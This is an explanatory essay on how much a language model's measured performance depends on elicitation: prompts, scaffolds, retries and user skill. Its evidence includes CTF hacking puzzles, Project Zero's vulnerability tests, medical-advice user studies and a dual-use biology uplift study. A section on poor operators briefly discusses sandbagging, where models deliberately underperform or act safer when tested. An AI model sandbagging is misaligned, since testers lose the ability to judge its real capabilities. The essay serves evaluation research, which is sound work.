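# How much AI performance depends on the person using the model: elicitation skill, expertise and age

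## What elicitation is, and what is claimed about who does it well

How well a large language model does on a task depends on the wording of the request, the tools and software around the model, the number of attempts it gets, and whether someone decides to retry after a failure. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting good performance out of a model that has already been trained. One view is that elicitation is a personal skill that people learn through heavy use of models rather than formal education, and that young practitioners are therefore often better at it than senior researchers.

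In early 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on its collection of open mathematics problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. The model solved none of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Soon afterwards, two people outside Epoch AI, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used the same model to get a correct solution to one of the problems. In *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI congratulates them as the people who "first elicited" the solution.

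The problem came from the mathematician Will Brian, who had conjectured the answer in a 2019 paper with Paul Larson. It concerns hypergraphs, which are sets of points together with groups of those points. The question is how many points a hypergraph can have if every point lies in some group and no selection of groups covers more than n points exactly once. The task was to beat the best known construction by a constant factor. Epoch AI published the problem with Brian's estimate that five to ten mathematicians had seriously attempted it and that an expert might need one to three months to solve it.

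It would be easy to conclude that Barreto and Price were simply better at using the model than Epoch's staff. The evidence is thinner than that. Epoch's announcement does not list the problems it ran, so the hypergraph problem may not have been among them. Epoch also finished its general testing software only after the solution had appeared. And there is luck. With the software finished, Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports, the staff gave several other models four attempts each: Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded once, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and a high-effort setting of GPT-5.4 succeeded twice. A model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts will fail four times running about 32% of the time (0.75 to the fourth power). Two equally able people could easily come away with opposite opinions of it. (Then again, knowing that a fifth attempt is worth the money is arguably part of the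 skill.)

A reader who commented under Epoch's announcement raised a different worry, citing Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. If people keep adjusting their prompts until the right answer comes out, the answer may be partly theirs. Epoch's later runs largely answer this objection, because the prompt it published states the problem, the best known bound and the required format, but gives no hint of a method. Epoch did not check whether those other models could also write out a full proof.

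### The basic terms

Capability here means what a model can do under the best conditions anyone could give it. It covers skills and not propensities, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways, although Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* concedes that the line is hard to draw precisely. Nobody observes capability directly, because every test uses one particular set of conditions and somebody may later find better ones. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have brought out previously hidden capabilities in numerous models, sometimes long after release. A test score is therefore a lower bound on capability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) says that an AI developer's test shows what its own prompts, software and budget brought out, and that an outsider with more computing power, or just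 different intuitions about the model's strengths, can exceed that result.

Elicitation is everything people do after training to bring out a model's performance on a task. The term is used mainly in safety testing, where testers want to avoid declaring a model harmless because they used it badly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, says testers should bring out abilities to whatever level the purpose of the test requires. But people do the same kind of thing in ordinary work, as when a lawyer rewrites a request three times before getting a usable contract clause.

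The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists five techniques in the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Applied to the hypergraph problem, they might look like this:

- Prompts that encourage planning or break up the task: ask the model to work out small cases first and look for a pattern.
- External tools: give it a Python interpreter, so that it can test whether a candidate hypergraph really satisfies the conditions.
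- Several answers, of which the best one counts: generate twenty constructions and keep the largest that passes the test.
- An agent scaffold: run the model's code automatically, return the error messages and have it revise, over and over.
- Several instances of the model together: have one write a proof and another hunt for gaps in it.

A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of steps. Inference compute is the computing used when a model answers, rather than when it is trained. Longer reasoning and repeated attempts both use more of it. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten extra times on its hardest tier of ordinary test problems, one of those runs solved a problem that no model had solved before, a result that a tester who stopped earlier might have missed.

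Elicitation skill is a person's ability to get high performance from a model when the model, the task and the budget are fixed. The budget has to be fixed because anyone with enough money can buy more attempts. The AI Security Institute draws much the same distinction. It says malicious users might differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, in the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the results, and in their access to computing power.

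The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a given test and the score it would get with better elicitation. Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of questions from a bare prompt and 65% once it has a search tool and a second try. The gap in the first test was at least 25 percentage points, and may have been larger, since 65% may not be the model's best possible score. This is why *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI performance, treats a claim about what a model can do as a claim only about a testing configuration if the elicitation method isn't stated.

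Some of the gap comes from mundane causes. METR, a research organisation that tests how far models can act on their own, published guidelines that separate "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A spurious failure has an easy fix that works across nearly all tasks. For example, a bug cuts off the end of the instructions, or the model submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR adds a middle category of trade-offs, in which a fix for one task causes trouble on another. For example, a model told to check every step may run out of budget before it finishes. METR describes its scheme as informed guesswork and had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these groups.

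Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if testers tune their prompts on a particular set of questions, because the score may not carry over to new ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns about both this kind of overfitting and underestimates.

A standalone score measures how well a model does a task with no person in the conversation. A person can still affect this score by writing the prompt or building the scaffold beforehand, but cannot correct or mislead the model once it has started. An assisted score measures how well a person does a task when working with the model. A human uplift study compares how people with and without a model perform on the same tasks.

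### Poor operators and models that hold back

A model may score low because the person using it elicits its abilities poorly, or because it deliberately performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, discusses sandbagging and the related problem of models that act safer and more cooperative in tests than they are. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, lists under-elicitation and deception by the model as separate risks that tests must minimise.

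A model can give a wrong answer because the prompt was badly written or because it is deliberately holding back, and the two cases can look identical in the results. A more skilful operator with the same model and budget will close a gap caused by poor prompting. If the model is failing deliberately, good prompting may achieve nothing, and testers may have to retrain the model or examine its internal workings. Only poor prompting depends on the operator's skill, and the claims about experience and age concern only that problem.

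Two cases are borderline. The first is a model that openly refuses a task on ethical grounds. It is not hiding anything, and METR counts such refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of further training usually removes them. The second, which METR considers a possibility, is a model that a developer has altered to fail one specific test while keeping most of the relevant ability. In that case the developer intends to deceive. METR thinks vigorous elicitation by outside testers makes this deception harder, so skill offers some protection even if a lack of it did not cause the low score.

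### Four things "experience" can mean

People who say that experience does or does not matter in using AI may mean any of four things by "experience". Credentials are formal signs of expertise, such as degrees, publications, job titles and seniority. Domain expertise is working knowledge of the task's subject. Tool experience is time spent using AI models and the software around them. The fourth is age, which people often use as a stand-in for the other three.

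Marta and Tom are invented examples. Marta is 61, left school at sixteen and has kept the books of small firms ever since. For the past two years she has spent most evenings building little programs with AI models. Tom is 27 and has a doctorate in machine learning and several published papers on training methods. He has seldom used a finished model for anything longer than an email, and he does not know what a trial balance is. Marta has domain expertise in accounting and experience with the tools, while Tom has the credentials and is younger.

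If Marta and Tom are given the same model and a year of ledgers containing an error, and Marta finds it first, the reason might be her decades of bookkeeping or her evenings with the models. Telling which would require a task that neither of them knows anything about, such as reconciling two sets of railway timetables. If Marta still does better, bookkeeping is no longer a good explanation, and neither her age nor her lack of a degree has held her back. With only two people to compare, though, she might simply be cleverer than Tom.

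Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Price was 23 and had no advanced training in mathematics, and that Barreto was a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge. They had been putting open problems to ChatGPT since late 2025, at first on the free version. Their success fits the idea that practice matters more than credentials, since they had months of practice and few credentials. But they were also young, and one of them was studying the subject, so it fits several other ideas as well. The case also became public because it was a success, and there is no record of similar people who tried open problems and failed.

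### The claim, premise by premise

Set out as an argument, the view has four premises:

1. Results from one model vary widely with the operator, meaning the person who writes the prompts, builds the scaffold and decides when to try again.
2. This variation reflects a skill that is distinct from credentials and from domain expertise.
3. The skill comes from hands-on use.
4. Younger people have more of it.

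The conclusion is that organisations that recruit and promote by credentials under-use AI models and underestimate what the models can do.

Only the variation in people's results that remains after accounting for luck and budget counts as evidence for Premise 1. Results would vary somewhat even if everyone were equally skilled, because models give different answers on different attempts and some people can afford more attempts than others.

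METR's guidelines partly support premise 2 and partly undercut it. METR proposes that when a bad habit causes a model to fail spuriously, an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject should be able to notice and correct it. That sounds like a skill separate from domain expertise. But METR counts a failure as real if the model lacked a fact or hint specific to one task, and someone who knows the subject is best placed to supply that. Subject knowledge also helps people notice that a fluent answer is wrong.

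The AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and finds that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. The craft part fits premise 3, since people generally learn a craft by doing it. Poor transfer also means that a thousand hours of practice with last year's model may help little with this year's. MIT Sloan describes prompting as "a learnable skill" that people can improve quickly even without instruction. If they do improve quickly, practice matters, but newcomers could soon catch up with experienced users.

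Premises 1 to 3 could all be true even if Premise 4 were false and age made no difference. Younger people might also be ahead on average only because they have had more practice. In that case, an older colleague with the same amount of practice would do just as well, and an employer would do better to ask about practice than about age.

The conclusion has two parts, that models are under-used and that they are underestimated, and each needs different support. Under-use follows from a shortage of skilled operators. Hiring by credentials would produce that shortage if people with credentials tended to be worse at elicitation, perhaps because they have had less time or inclination to use the tools, and if training did not make up the difference. If credentials and elicitation skill were unrelated, the organisation would end up with an ordinary share of skilled operators. For underestimation,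 it is enough that the people who judge a model are poor at using it and mistake their own results for its limits.

Policy partly determines who does the judging. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists a doctorate, recognised publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience as one example of a suitable qualification for teams that test a model's most serious risks. It also accepts people who have designed an established test method for the risk, or who have worked for three years in a relevant field. Self-taught people could qualify through equivalent experience, and anyone who has designed such a test has probably spent a good deal of time with models. However, the list does not mention time spent using models as a qualification in its own right.

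## How far prompts, tools and scaffolds move a model's score

Premise 1, that results from one model vary widely with the operator, is easiest to check with standalone scores. If a model gets two different scores on the same automated test, the cause is either chance or something a person decided before the test.

### A hacking test that GPT-4o seemed to fail

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 "capture the flag" puzzles, security exercises at high-school level. Each hides a short piece of text, the flag, and a program checks whether the model has found it. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives the usual account. Testers first got up to 40% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a team at Palisade Research, the AI safety group where Petrov and Volkov work, then got 92% in five weeks. On 100 puzzles, that would mean better elicitation recovered 52 of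 the 60 initial failures, or about 87%.

The starting figure is wrong, as it happens. The 40% dates from 2023, before GPT-4o existed, and belongs to the older GPT-4. The Palisade team's own paper has a fairer baseline. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, left out 15 puzzles, most of which needed web resources that were no longer available, and ran GPT-4o on the other 85 in a scaffold much like the original. It solved 26 with one attempt at each. In the team's new scaffold, with up to five attempts at each, it solved 79. That recovers 53 of 59 failures, or 90%, so the popular figure survives the correction. (The paper's headline score of 95%, or 81 puzzles, had help from a stronger model, o1-preview, which wrote the plans.)

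Many of the old failures were spurious in METR's sense, and most of the changes were routine. The old scaffold allowed the model ten commands per attempt and showed it only its last five steps, with each result cut to 500 characters. The model often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. The new scaffold allowed 30 turns and showed the full history, with up to 3,500 characters per result. The team also installed programs that the model kept trying to use, and set a fixed output format so that fewer commands failed. They added a planning step and ReAct, a prompting method that has the model write down a thought before each action.

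Turtayev and colleagues attribute most of the gain to ReAct. They also took their best version, which solved 81 puzzles, and undid one change at a time. It solved 73 without the fixed output format, 77 with ten turns instead of 30, and 78 without either the planning step or the extra programs. None of these comes close to undoing the gain. Either the changes have partly overlapping effects, or much of the gain comes from things the team never removed, like the written thoughts and the longer memory.

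Some of the gain came from extra attempts. With ten attempts in the old scaffold, GPT-4o solved 43 puzzles, so retrying alone accounts for 17 of the 53 extra puzzles, about a third. The redesign added the other 36 with half as many attempts. It did allow more turns in total, 150 (five attempts of 30) against 100 in the old scaffold. But GPT-4o still solved 77 puzzles in the redesigned scaffold with ten turns per attempt, or 50 in all, so the extra turns can't explain much of the remaining gain.

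Skill probably accounts for some of those 36 puzzles, but so does five weeks of labour, which the earlier testers may not have had to spare. The methods were not secret, since Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, who built the software behind the test, had already tried ReAct on other tasks (*InterCode*, 2023). Measuring skill would mean giving several teams the same model and the same five weeks. Petrov and Volkov have since held open contests in elicitation, but without equalising the teams' effort.

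Memorisation may also have raised the scores. The Palisade agents sometimes submitted a flag that belonged to a different puzzle, which suggests that the training data included some of the answers. When the team told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, seven of them so quickly that the puzzles may just have been easy. But both scaffolds used GPT-4o, so memorisation is a poor explanation for the difference between their scores.

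### Google's rerun of Meta's security tests

In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests on which language models scored poorly. Its testers gave each model a program's source code and required an answer with no written reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google's Project Zero, thought this was unrealistically hard. They built a scaffold called Naptime, which let models reason at length, use software tools and check their answers. With it, the best score rose from 5% to 100% on the "buffer overflow" tests and from 24% to 76% on the "advanced memory corruption" tests.

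Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt up to 20 times per problem, which shows the effect of retrying on its own. On the buffer overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2% with one attempt at the original prompt and 20% with 20 attempts. In Naptime it scored 71% with one attempt, so hardly any of the gain over the original prompt could have come from retrying.

The memory corruption result is smaller than it first appears. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16% in Meta's paper, not 24%. Glazunov and Brand had also improved the way the test detects success, which alone raised scores on the old prompt. They then noticed that some of the problems had an unintended easy solution. With that solution removed and the same detection method used on both sides of the comparison, Naptime raised the score by 6 percentage points with one attempt and 23 with twenty.

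| Test and model | Old setup, one attempt | Old setup, many attempts | New setup, one attempt | New setup, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o | 26 of 85 | 43 of 85 (10 attempts) | – | 79 of 85 (5 attempts) |
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% (20 attempts) | 71% | 100% (20 attempts) |
| Memory corruption (corrected), GPT-4 Turbo | 26% | 32% (20 attempts) | 32% | 55% (20 attempts) |

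In the corrected memory corruption tests, the score with the old prompt did not improve between the tenth and twentieth attempts, while the score with Naptime kept rising. Retrying helps more in a good setup, so someone who gives up on a model after twenty tries with a bad prompt has learned little about what it can do.

The tools did not help every model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest, scored 19% on the buffer overflow tests with twenty attempts at the old prompt and 21% in Naptime. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% in Naptime until Glazunov and Brand added one sentence stating the task plainly, and then it reached 72%. They had modelled Naptime on how human security researchers work, so their domain expertise probably helped. Turtayev and colleagues, by contrast, mostly used general methods from the AI literature.

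### Measuring the gain in training compute

A rise from 5% to 100% on one test and a rise from 60% to 70% on another are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model whose developer trained it with an amount of computing C. Measure its score with some technique added, such as a better prompt. Then estimate C′, the amount of computing it would take to train a model that reaches the same score without the technique. The gain is the ratio of the two:

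compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Their figures for "chain of thought" prompting show how this works. This technique gives the model a few examples of step-by-step reasoning so that it reasons the same way before answering. Google had trained versions of its PaLM model with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the same amount of text, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their size. On school mathematics problems, the smaller model with chain of thought beat the larger one without it. Matching the prompt's effect by training alone would therefore have taken about 9 times as much compute (540/62).

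Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20, which is the source of the claim that elicitation can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute. The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their numbers from other papers. These were often the papers that introduced each technique, and their authors had an incentive to pick tests where it worked. The gains are also narrow. Toolformer, a small model that researchers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a translation system, had a gain above 20 on factual and mathematical questions but showed no significant improvement in translation. Chain of thought makes the model write up to ten times as much, so part of its advantage would disappear with a fixed budget for inference compute.

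### The same model in different scaffolds, 2025 and 2026

All these results come from models that are now old. Newer comparisons mostly change the scaffold, and they disagree about how much it matters.

The same model can score very differently in different scaffolds. *SWE-bench* tests models on repairing real bugs in published software, and its public leaderboard lists many models in more than one scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports a median difference of 15.6 percentage points between a model's best and worst scaffold on that leaderboard. Repeat entries of the same model in the same scaffold, made on different dates, differ by a median of 5.4 points, so chance and small revisions explain some of the spread but not most of it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changes scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking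 on a checked subset of the same test. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, the models it retested improved significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

Leaderboard entries differ in many ways at once, so a controlled experiment is better evidence. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop, and the other two made the model plan first. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points if runs spoiled by a software bug are excluded, or 14 if they are counted as failures. GPT-5.5's score changed by only 6 points. The ReAct loop also had a web browser where the other scaffolds had a search function, so planning may not explain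 all of the difference.

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) found almost no benefit from replacing METR's usual simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built around their own models. People had asked whether METR was underrating models by not using these products. METR measured the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time, then resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples for Opus 4.5, while Codex came out ahead in only 14.5% for GPT-5. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its result.

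These findings conflict less than they appear to, because METR compared scaffolds that competent people had already debugged, whereas a leaderboard also includes weak ones. Avoiding a bad setup seems to matter much more than building an excellent one. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, Claude Opus 4.5 fixes 76.8% of bugs with a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one.

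A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds by solving different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Opus 4.5 scores 82.1% in each of two scaffolds on a test of reproducing published research, but on 12 of the 39 tasks it succeeds in only one of them. It must have solved 32 tasks in each scaffold, including six that it failed in the other, so it solved 38 of the 39 in at least one. Some of the difference is luck, since results would also vary between two runs of the same scaffold. Even so, a person who switches tools after a failure may solve more tasks than either score suggests.

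A scaffold that works well on one kind of task may not work well on another. ReAct raised GPT-4o's score the most on the hacking puzzles, but in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) it was the worst scaffold for all three models tested on customer-service tasks. GPT-4o's score fell from 67% to 40%, though the experiment used only 15 tasks, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable. A scaffold can also inflate a score. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine tests and had to discard one customer-service scaffold because it had leaked test data to the models.

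Which model ranks best can depend on the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how similar the rankings of the same models are under different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimate is 0.85 for a test of reproducing research and 0.15 for a test of using websites, though the second figure has a wide range of uncertainty.

All this evidence is limited as support for premise 1 because it compares setups, while the premise is about people. If everyone used the same good scaffold, none of these gaps would separate one operator from another, and a published 100-line scaffold is easy to copy. The experiments show that people's choices can change a score by tens of points, but they don't measure how much those choices vary from person to person.

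### Do newer models need less coaxing?

There is a reasonable case that all of this matters less than it used to. The survey of scaffold design gives a range of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on bug fixing, depending on the scaffold, and of only 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. A narrower range is partly what one would expect when scores are high, because there are fewer failures left to fix. But the share of failures that the best scaffold recovers has fallen too, from about 30% to about 16%. (The survey also lists fewer scaffolds for the newer models, which by itself tends to narrow the range.)

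Starace's results point the other way. Before the experiment, Starace publicly registered a prediction that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. But the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from planning scaffolds on the harder questions. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money, however. Planning scaffolds may do some of what reasoning mode would have done anyway, in which case the gains would be smaller in normal use.

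The decline is clearest for tricks of wording. Many guides to AI advise users to open with a phrase like "you are a world-class physicist". *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton business school, tested that advice on six models. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, the researchers used nearly 200 doctoral-level questions from one test and 300 from another, and compared expert personas with no persona, the wrong kind of expert, and personas such as a child or a layperson. Expert personas gave no consistent improvement, even when the expertise matched the question. Telling models to answer as a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six. Models given the wrong expert role sometimes refused to answer on the grounds that they lacked the expertise, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

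Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, says that when language models first appeared, people assumed personas would help, but "it matters less today". The study didn't test older models, so it can't show that personas have become less useful. They may never have helped much with factual questions.

Expert roles do change the style of an answer. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini with and without expert roles, and had another model grade the answers out of 5. The average grade was 4.39 without a role and 4.38 with the best method of choosing one, but the grade for depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and the grade for clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Roles helped a little with requests for advice and hurt a little with requests for explanation. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and the grading model may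 have scored length and jargon as depth, so the gain in depth may be partly false.

Telling a model to "think step by step" is now mostly unnecessary because current reasoning models do it without being asked. Davidson and colleagues had already found in 2023 that chain of thought produced smaller gains on newer models. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings for one of OpenAI's reasoning models on 198 hard science questions, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, about as much as they vary between runs with the same prompt and settings.

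Developers who build on these models describe something similar with scaffolds. In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, interviews engineers at Ramp, a finance software company. Rahul Sengottuvelu, Ramp's technology chief, says his team keeps removing scaffolding "because the model has just outgrown the harness". Ramp wants its prompts to state what needs doing, not how to do it. Austin Ray, an engineer there, keeps a short file of standing instructions, an idea he credits to Cherny's posts. Anthropic published the interview to promote its product, so it isn't neutral evidence, but Ramp probably wouldn't discard its own work just for an advertisement.

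Ramp's engineers still put effort into giving the model access to code, error logs and support tickets, and into reading records of single runs to find where it went wrong and whether it lacked a tool or information. Cherny says a further step, when the model struggles, is to have it organise many copies of itself and check their work, which he regards as another form of inference compute. The model does the organising, but in his example a person noticed that it was struggling and asked for the extra effort.

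Kapoor and colleagues found that raising a model's reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their runs. They also found that one test's instruction not to guess made Claude Opus 4.1 withhold answers it had found. Technical competence matters too, because an operator who doesn't know about faults in the setup will blame the model for them. Epoch AI ran identical open models through different hosting companies and got different scores, because some companies cut answers short and one ignored the setting for reasoning effort. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between its own interface and the standard one.

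One explanation for this pattern is reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained by trying many tasks and being rewarded for success. It works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. For those tasks the developer has, in effect, already done the elicitation, so a clever prompt adds little. Some researchers conclude that the elicitation gap has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, at least without enormous spending on inference. They accept that models may still be under-elicited on messier work, but think we can roughly bound their potential there by assuming they could do as well as on comparable checkable tasks.

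Their critics reply that nobody can list the techniques people will discover over the next three years, and that nobody could three years ago either. A good test would be to elicit the best model of 18 months ago as well as anyone now can, and see whether it matches today's models. GPT-4o solved 79 of the hacking puzzles in Palisade's new scaffold, while the stronger o1-preview solved 49 with one attempt in the old scaffold. That is a small precedent, but it dates from 2024, before most of the training that is supposed to have closed the gap.

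Even in programming, automatic checks can only partly judge the work. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automated tests. METR doesn't treat this as a fundamental limit on the models, because they had no chance to revise their work in response to comments, as a human developer would.

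## When a person with a model does worse than the model alone

Most people use AI models without building a scaffold. They type a question, read the reply and decide what to do, so their results also depend on what they think to mention and whether they believe the answer. Comparing the model's score alone with the score of people using it on the same task gives a rough idea of how much performance is lost in these exchanges.

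### Ten medical scenarios

In the best-known comparison, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two each of ten written scenarios. In one, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, drew up the lists of relevant conditions.

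Bean and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, which implies a success rate of a little under half. The models alone were right about the course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

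The 60-point gap in naming conditions is probably somewhat inflated. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so listing more conditions gave more chances to be right, and the models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation while participants wrote down only 1.33. Only one answer was allowed for the course of action, and there the gap averaged 12 or 13 points, which is still a poor result for people using a capable model. For Llama 3, that gap was not statistically significant.

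### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which splits the loss into two steps.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Named one in the conversation | User named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

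With all three models, users lost at least as much by not using a correct suggestion as by never getting one.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them the user's first message left out something the model needed. In seven of those 16 the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person whose scenario described gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some users mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be causing the symptoms, and so got narrow answers.

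The models also made mistakes. Twice, a model made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Twice, a model focused on a minor term in the message ("Saudi Arabia", in one case) and wrote about that instead. One model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

Two users described the headache scenario to GPT-4o in nearly the same words and got opposite advice. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care, which was correct because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Only the second user had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of such a bleed. Bean and colleagues treat the conflicting advice as inconsistency in the model, but the model may have been responding to this detail, in which case a word or two from the user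 determined the advice.

It's hard to blame users much for ignoring some of the models' suggestions, since only 34.0% of the conditions that the models mentioned were correct. Of the conditions that users wrote down at the end, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. People without medical training had little to go on except tone, and two of them said they trusted the model because it seemed confident or human-like. One user cleverly held back some of the symptoms, then used them to check the model's suggestions.

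A side experiment bears more directly on premise 1 because it kept the models and changed the operator. Bean and colleagues replaced the human participants with GPT-4o, which they told to play a patient with no medical knowledge and consult the same three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did, so a better operator could get much better results from the same models. However, GPT-4o presumably knew some medicine despite its role, and its scores on the ten scenarios were unrelated to those of the human participants, so it is a poor guide to which people would do well or why.

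### Newer models, and chatbots that ask the questions

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. All three models are now well out of date, and none was a reasoning model like those commonly used today. The researchers expected newer models to do better on medical tests but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit.

Nobody appears to have published a full repeat with current models. The closest is a completed Chinese trial with 6,360 participants, listed on Veeva's clinical-trials site as *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*. Participants in one group answered a medical question unaided, then answered it again after using one of two DeepSeek models, while another group used a search engine. Comparing the answers from before and after would show how much each person gained, but the results do not seem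 to be out yet.

The evidence is better on the first of the two losses, the information that users leave out. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) put a medical chatbot into the Fitbit health app and randomly assigned 13,917 users to one of five versions, to which they described their own symptoms. All five ran on Google's Gemini models but had different instructions. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four pressed for more information, with either standard questions from medical training or questions the model chose itself.

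The four interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led one, counting an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five. The interviewing chatbot drew out details that people had failed to volunteer. Accuracy did not differ significantly between questions that came from medical training and questions that came from the model. The researchers work for Google, which makes both the model and the app, and they could check accuracy only for users who later reported a diagnosis from a clinician. Still, users were randomly assigned, so it is unlikely that one version got better users.

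However, this experiment does not repeat the one by Bean and colleagues. The *SymptomAI* result covers only the chatbot's conclusions. A user could still read a correct list of diagnoses and pick the wrong one, so the second loss might be as large as before.

### Novices with more time

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models did far better than novices without them. The researchers, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, used eight sets of difficult biology tasks and gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

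The study had two cohorts. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects like English and philosophy answered many written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, typically did one long task each, either with models or without. When models were allowed, participants could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Otherwise, they could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries in the search results.

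Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than the others, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, roughly three and a half times as high. This is a big improvement, but the novices with models still got most answers wrong.

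Experts had answered four of the task sets without models, and the novices with models beat them on three. These are average scores for some of the sets, with the three that allowed several correct answers labelled A to C:

| Task set | Novices without models | Novices with models | Experts without models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Set B | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
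| Set C | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
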